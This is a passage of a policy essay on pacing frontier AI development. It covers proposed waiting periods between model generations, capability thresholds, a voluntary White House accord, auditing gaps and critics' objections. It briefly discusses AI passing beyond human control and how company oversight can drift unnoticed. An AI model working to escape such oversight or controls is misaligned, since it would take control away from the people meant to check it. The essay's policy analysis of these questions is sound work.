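Lawmakers have shown some interest in company-level duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating AI development for three years. A rule that covers companies settles who has duties, but someone still has to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and that decision can also drift.

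### Limits on pace

A rolling anchor can also serve as a brake if the rule slows whoever moves the frontier. Amodei proposed two limits of this kind in his November 2026 essay, as part of an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
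- Government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A new, significantly more capable model has to wait before it can help improve its successors.
- Capability thresholds block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up.

The waiting period would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research.

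If each generation of models helps to build the next, a waiting period limits how many can follow one another in a year, to about 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 percent to that time. If AI shortens a generation to one month, the same wait adds almost 50 percent, and a 60- to 90-day wait makes it take three to four times as long. The wait therefore has the largest effect when progress is very fast, which is when Amodei wants it.

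It limits the number of steps but not their size, so a developer could save up improvements and make fewer, larger jumps. The legislative version also has the opposite gap, because a series of small gains might never count as "significantly" greater. Anthropic's own pledge leaves out that word but doesn't specify clearly whose frontier a model has to advance. If the pledge means the whole industry's, a model that only catches up with a rival would not have to wait. Someone also has to decide which research is about capabilities, since work that makes a model more reliable can make it more capable too.

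Once the wait is over, developers can make full use of the new frontier to build the next one. Only the fifth principle could hold models below a certain level. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested in September that governments might instead limit the computing used for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Thresholds would resist drift if the agency defined the dangerous abilities in advance and judged safeguards by the harm they must prevent, rather than by the industry's usual practice, since the whole industry could fall short.

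OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. As Parekh describes it, companies would share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and raise them only as safeguards are proven. Human ability is a more stable baseline than the latest model, if the comparison is with people working without AI. The proposal includes no government role or means of enforcement.

### The White House accord

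Two months earlier, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the audits are both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

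These terms concern who checks a company's work, and a company could meet all of them at any pace of progress. They could still help against one kind of drift, because an auditor can notice when a company departs from its own policy. But if the company has already loosened that policy, the auditor may find nothing wrong. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the arrangement as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves.

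### Objections to pacing from both sides

Some critics consider Amodei's limits far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. A 14-day delay for each generation would then postpone that point by only 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, or longer if the agency extended the minimum. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the company's broader strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices, arguing that this also encourages others to race and that the practices they copy are still inadequate.

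In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but doubts that a company winning the race should set its speed. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly addresses this by giving government the power to block training. But until a legislature acts, Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors.

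Opponents of regulation worry about losing that race. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, citing China, and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off policy, told Amodei that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission.

The concern about China has some merit. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, two to six waiting periods of 60 to 90 days could use up that lead, although the real loss would be smaller because work continues with older models. Amodei proposes keeping the lead through stricter export controls. He also rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls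 for AI guardrails in new essay*.

An agency with the power to stop training could abuse it. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. That would also protect against drift, because a state could act if a federal threshold went out of date.

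There is a little evidence that extra time helps. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that delaying Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed without the delay.

### When a fixed line is the worse choice

A fixed threshold keeps its meaning over time, but it also keeps any mistakes in how it was set. If the measure is poor, a fixed number can be worse than a rough comparison with current models. Compute is the clearest example, since a threshold of 10^26 operations stays the same while developers learn to build dangerous models below it. Developers may also deliberately stay below the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a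 measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

A fixed line can also become too strict after defenses improve. Suppose regulators set it at 110 because a model with that score can break into most hospitals' computer systems. If hospitals then repair those systems so well that an attacker needs a model at 130, keeping the line at 110 burdens developers without protecting patients. Regulators should raise the line, but only once most hospitals have made the repairs, not when a repair merely exists or when models that score 160 arrive. Regulators can test a proposed change by asking whether the reason for it would still hold if every rival model disappeared.

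Early thresholds are often guesses. The 2023 letter set one at GPT-4, and later laboratory evidence suggested that this was too low for at least one biological danger. When nobody knows where the danger begins, regulators may learn more from a rolling threshold that triggers testing of new models than from a fixed one that triggers restrictions. They can set a fixed threshold once they have evidence for where it belongs.

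The guess can also be too high. If a hundred small models working together can do what no single model can, a fixed line at 110 for each model would leave the whole system uncovered.
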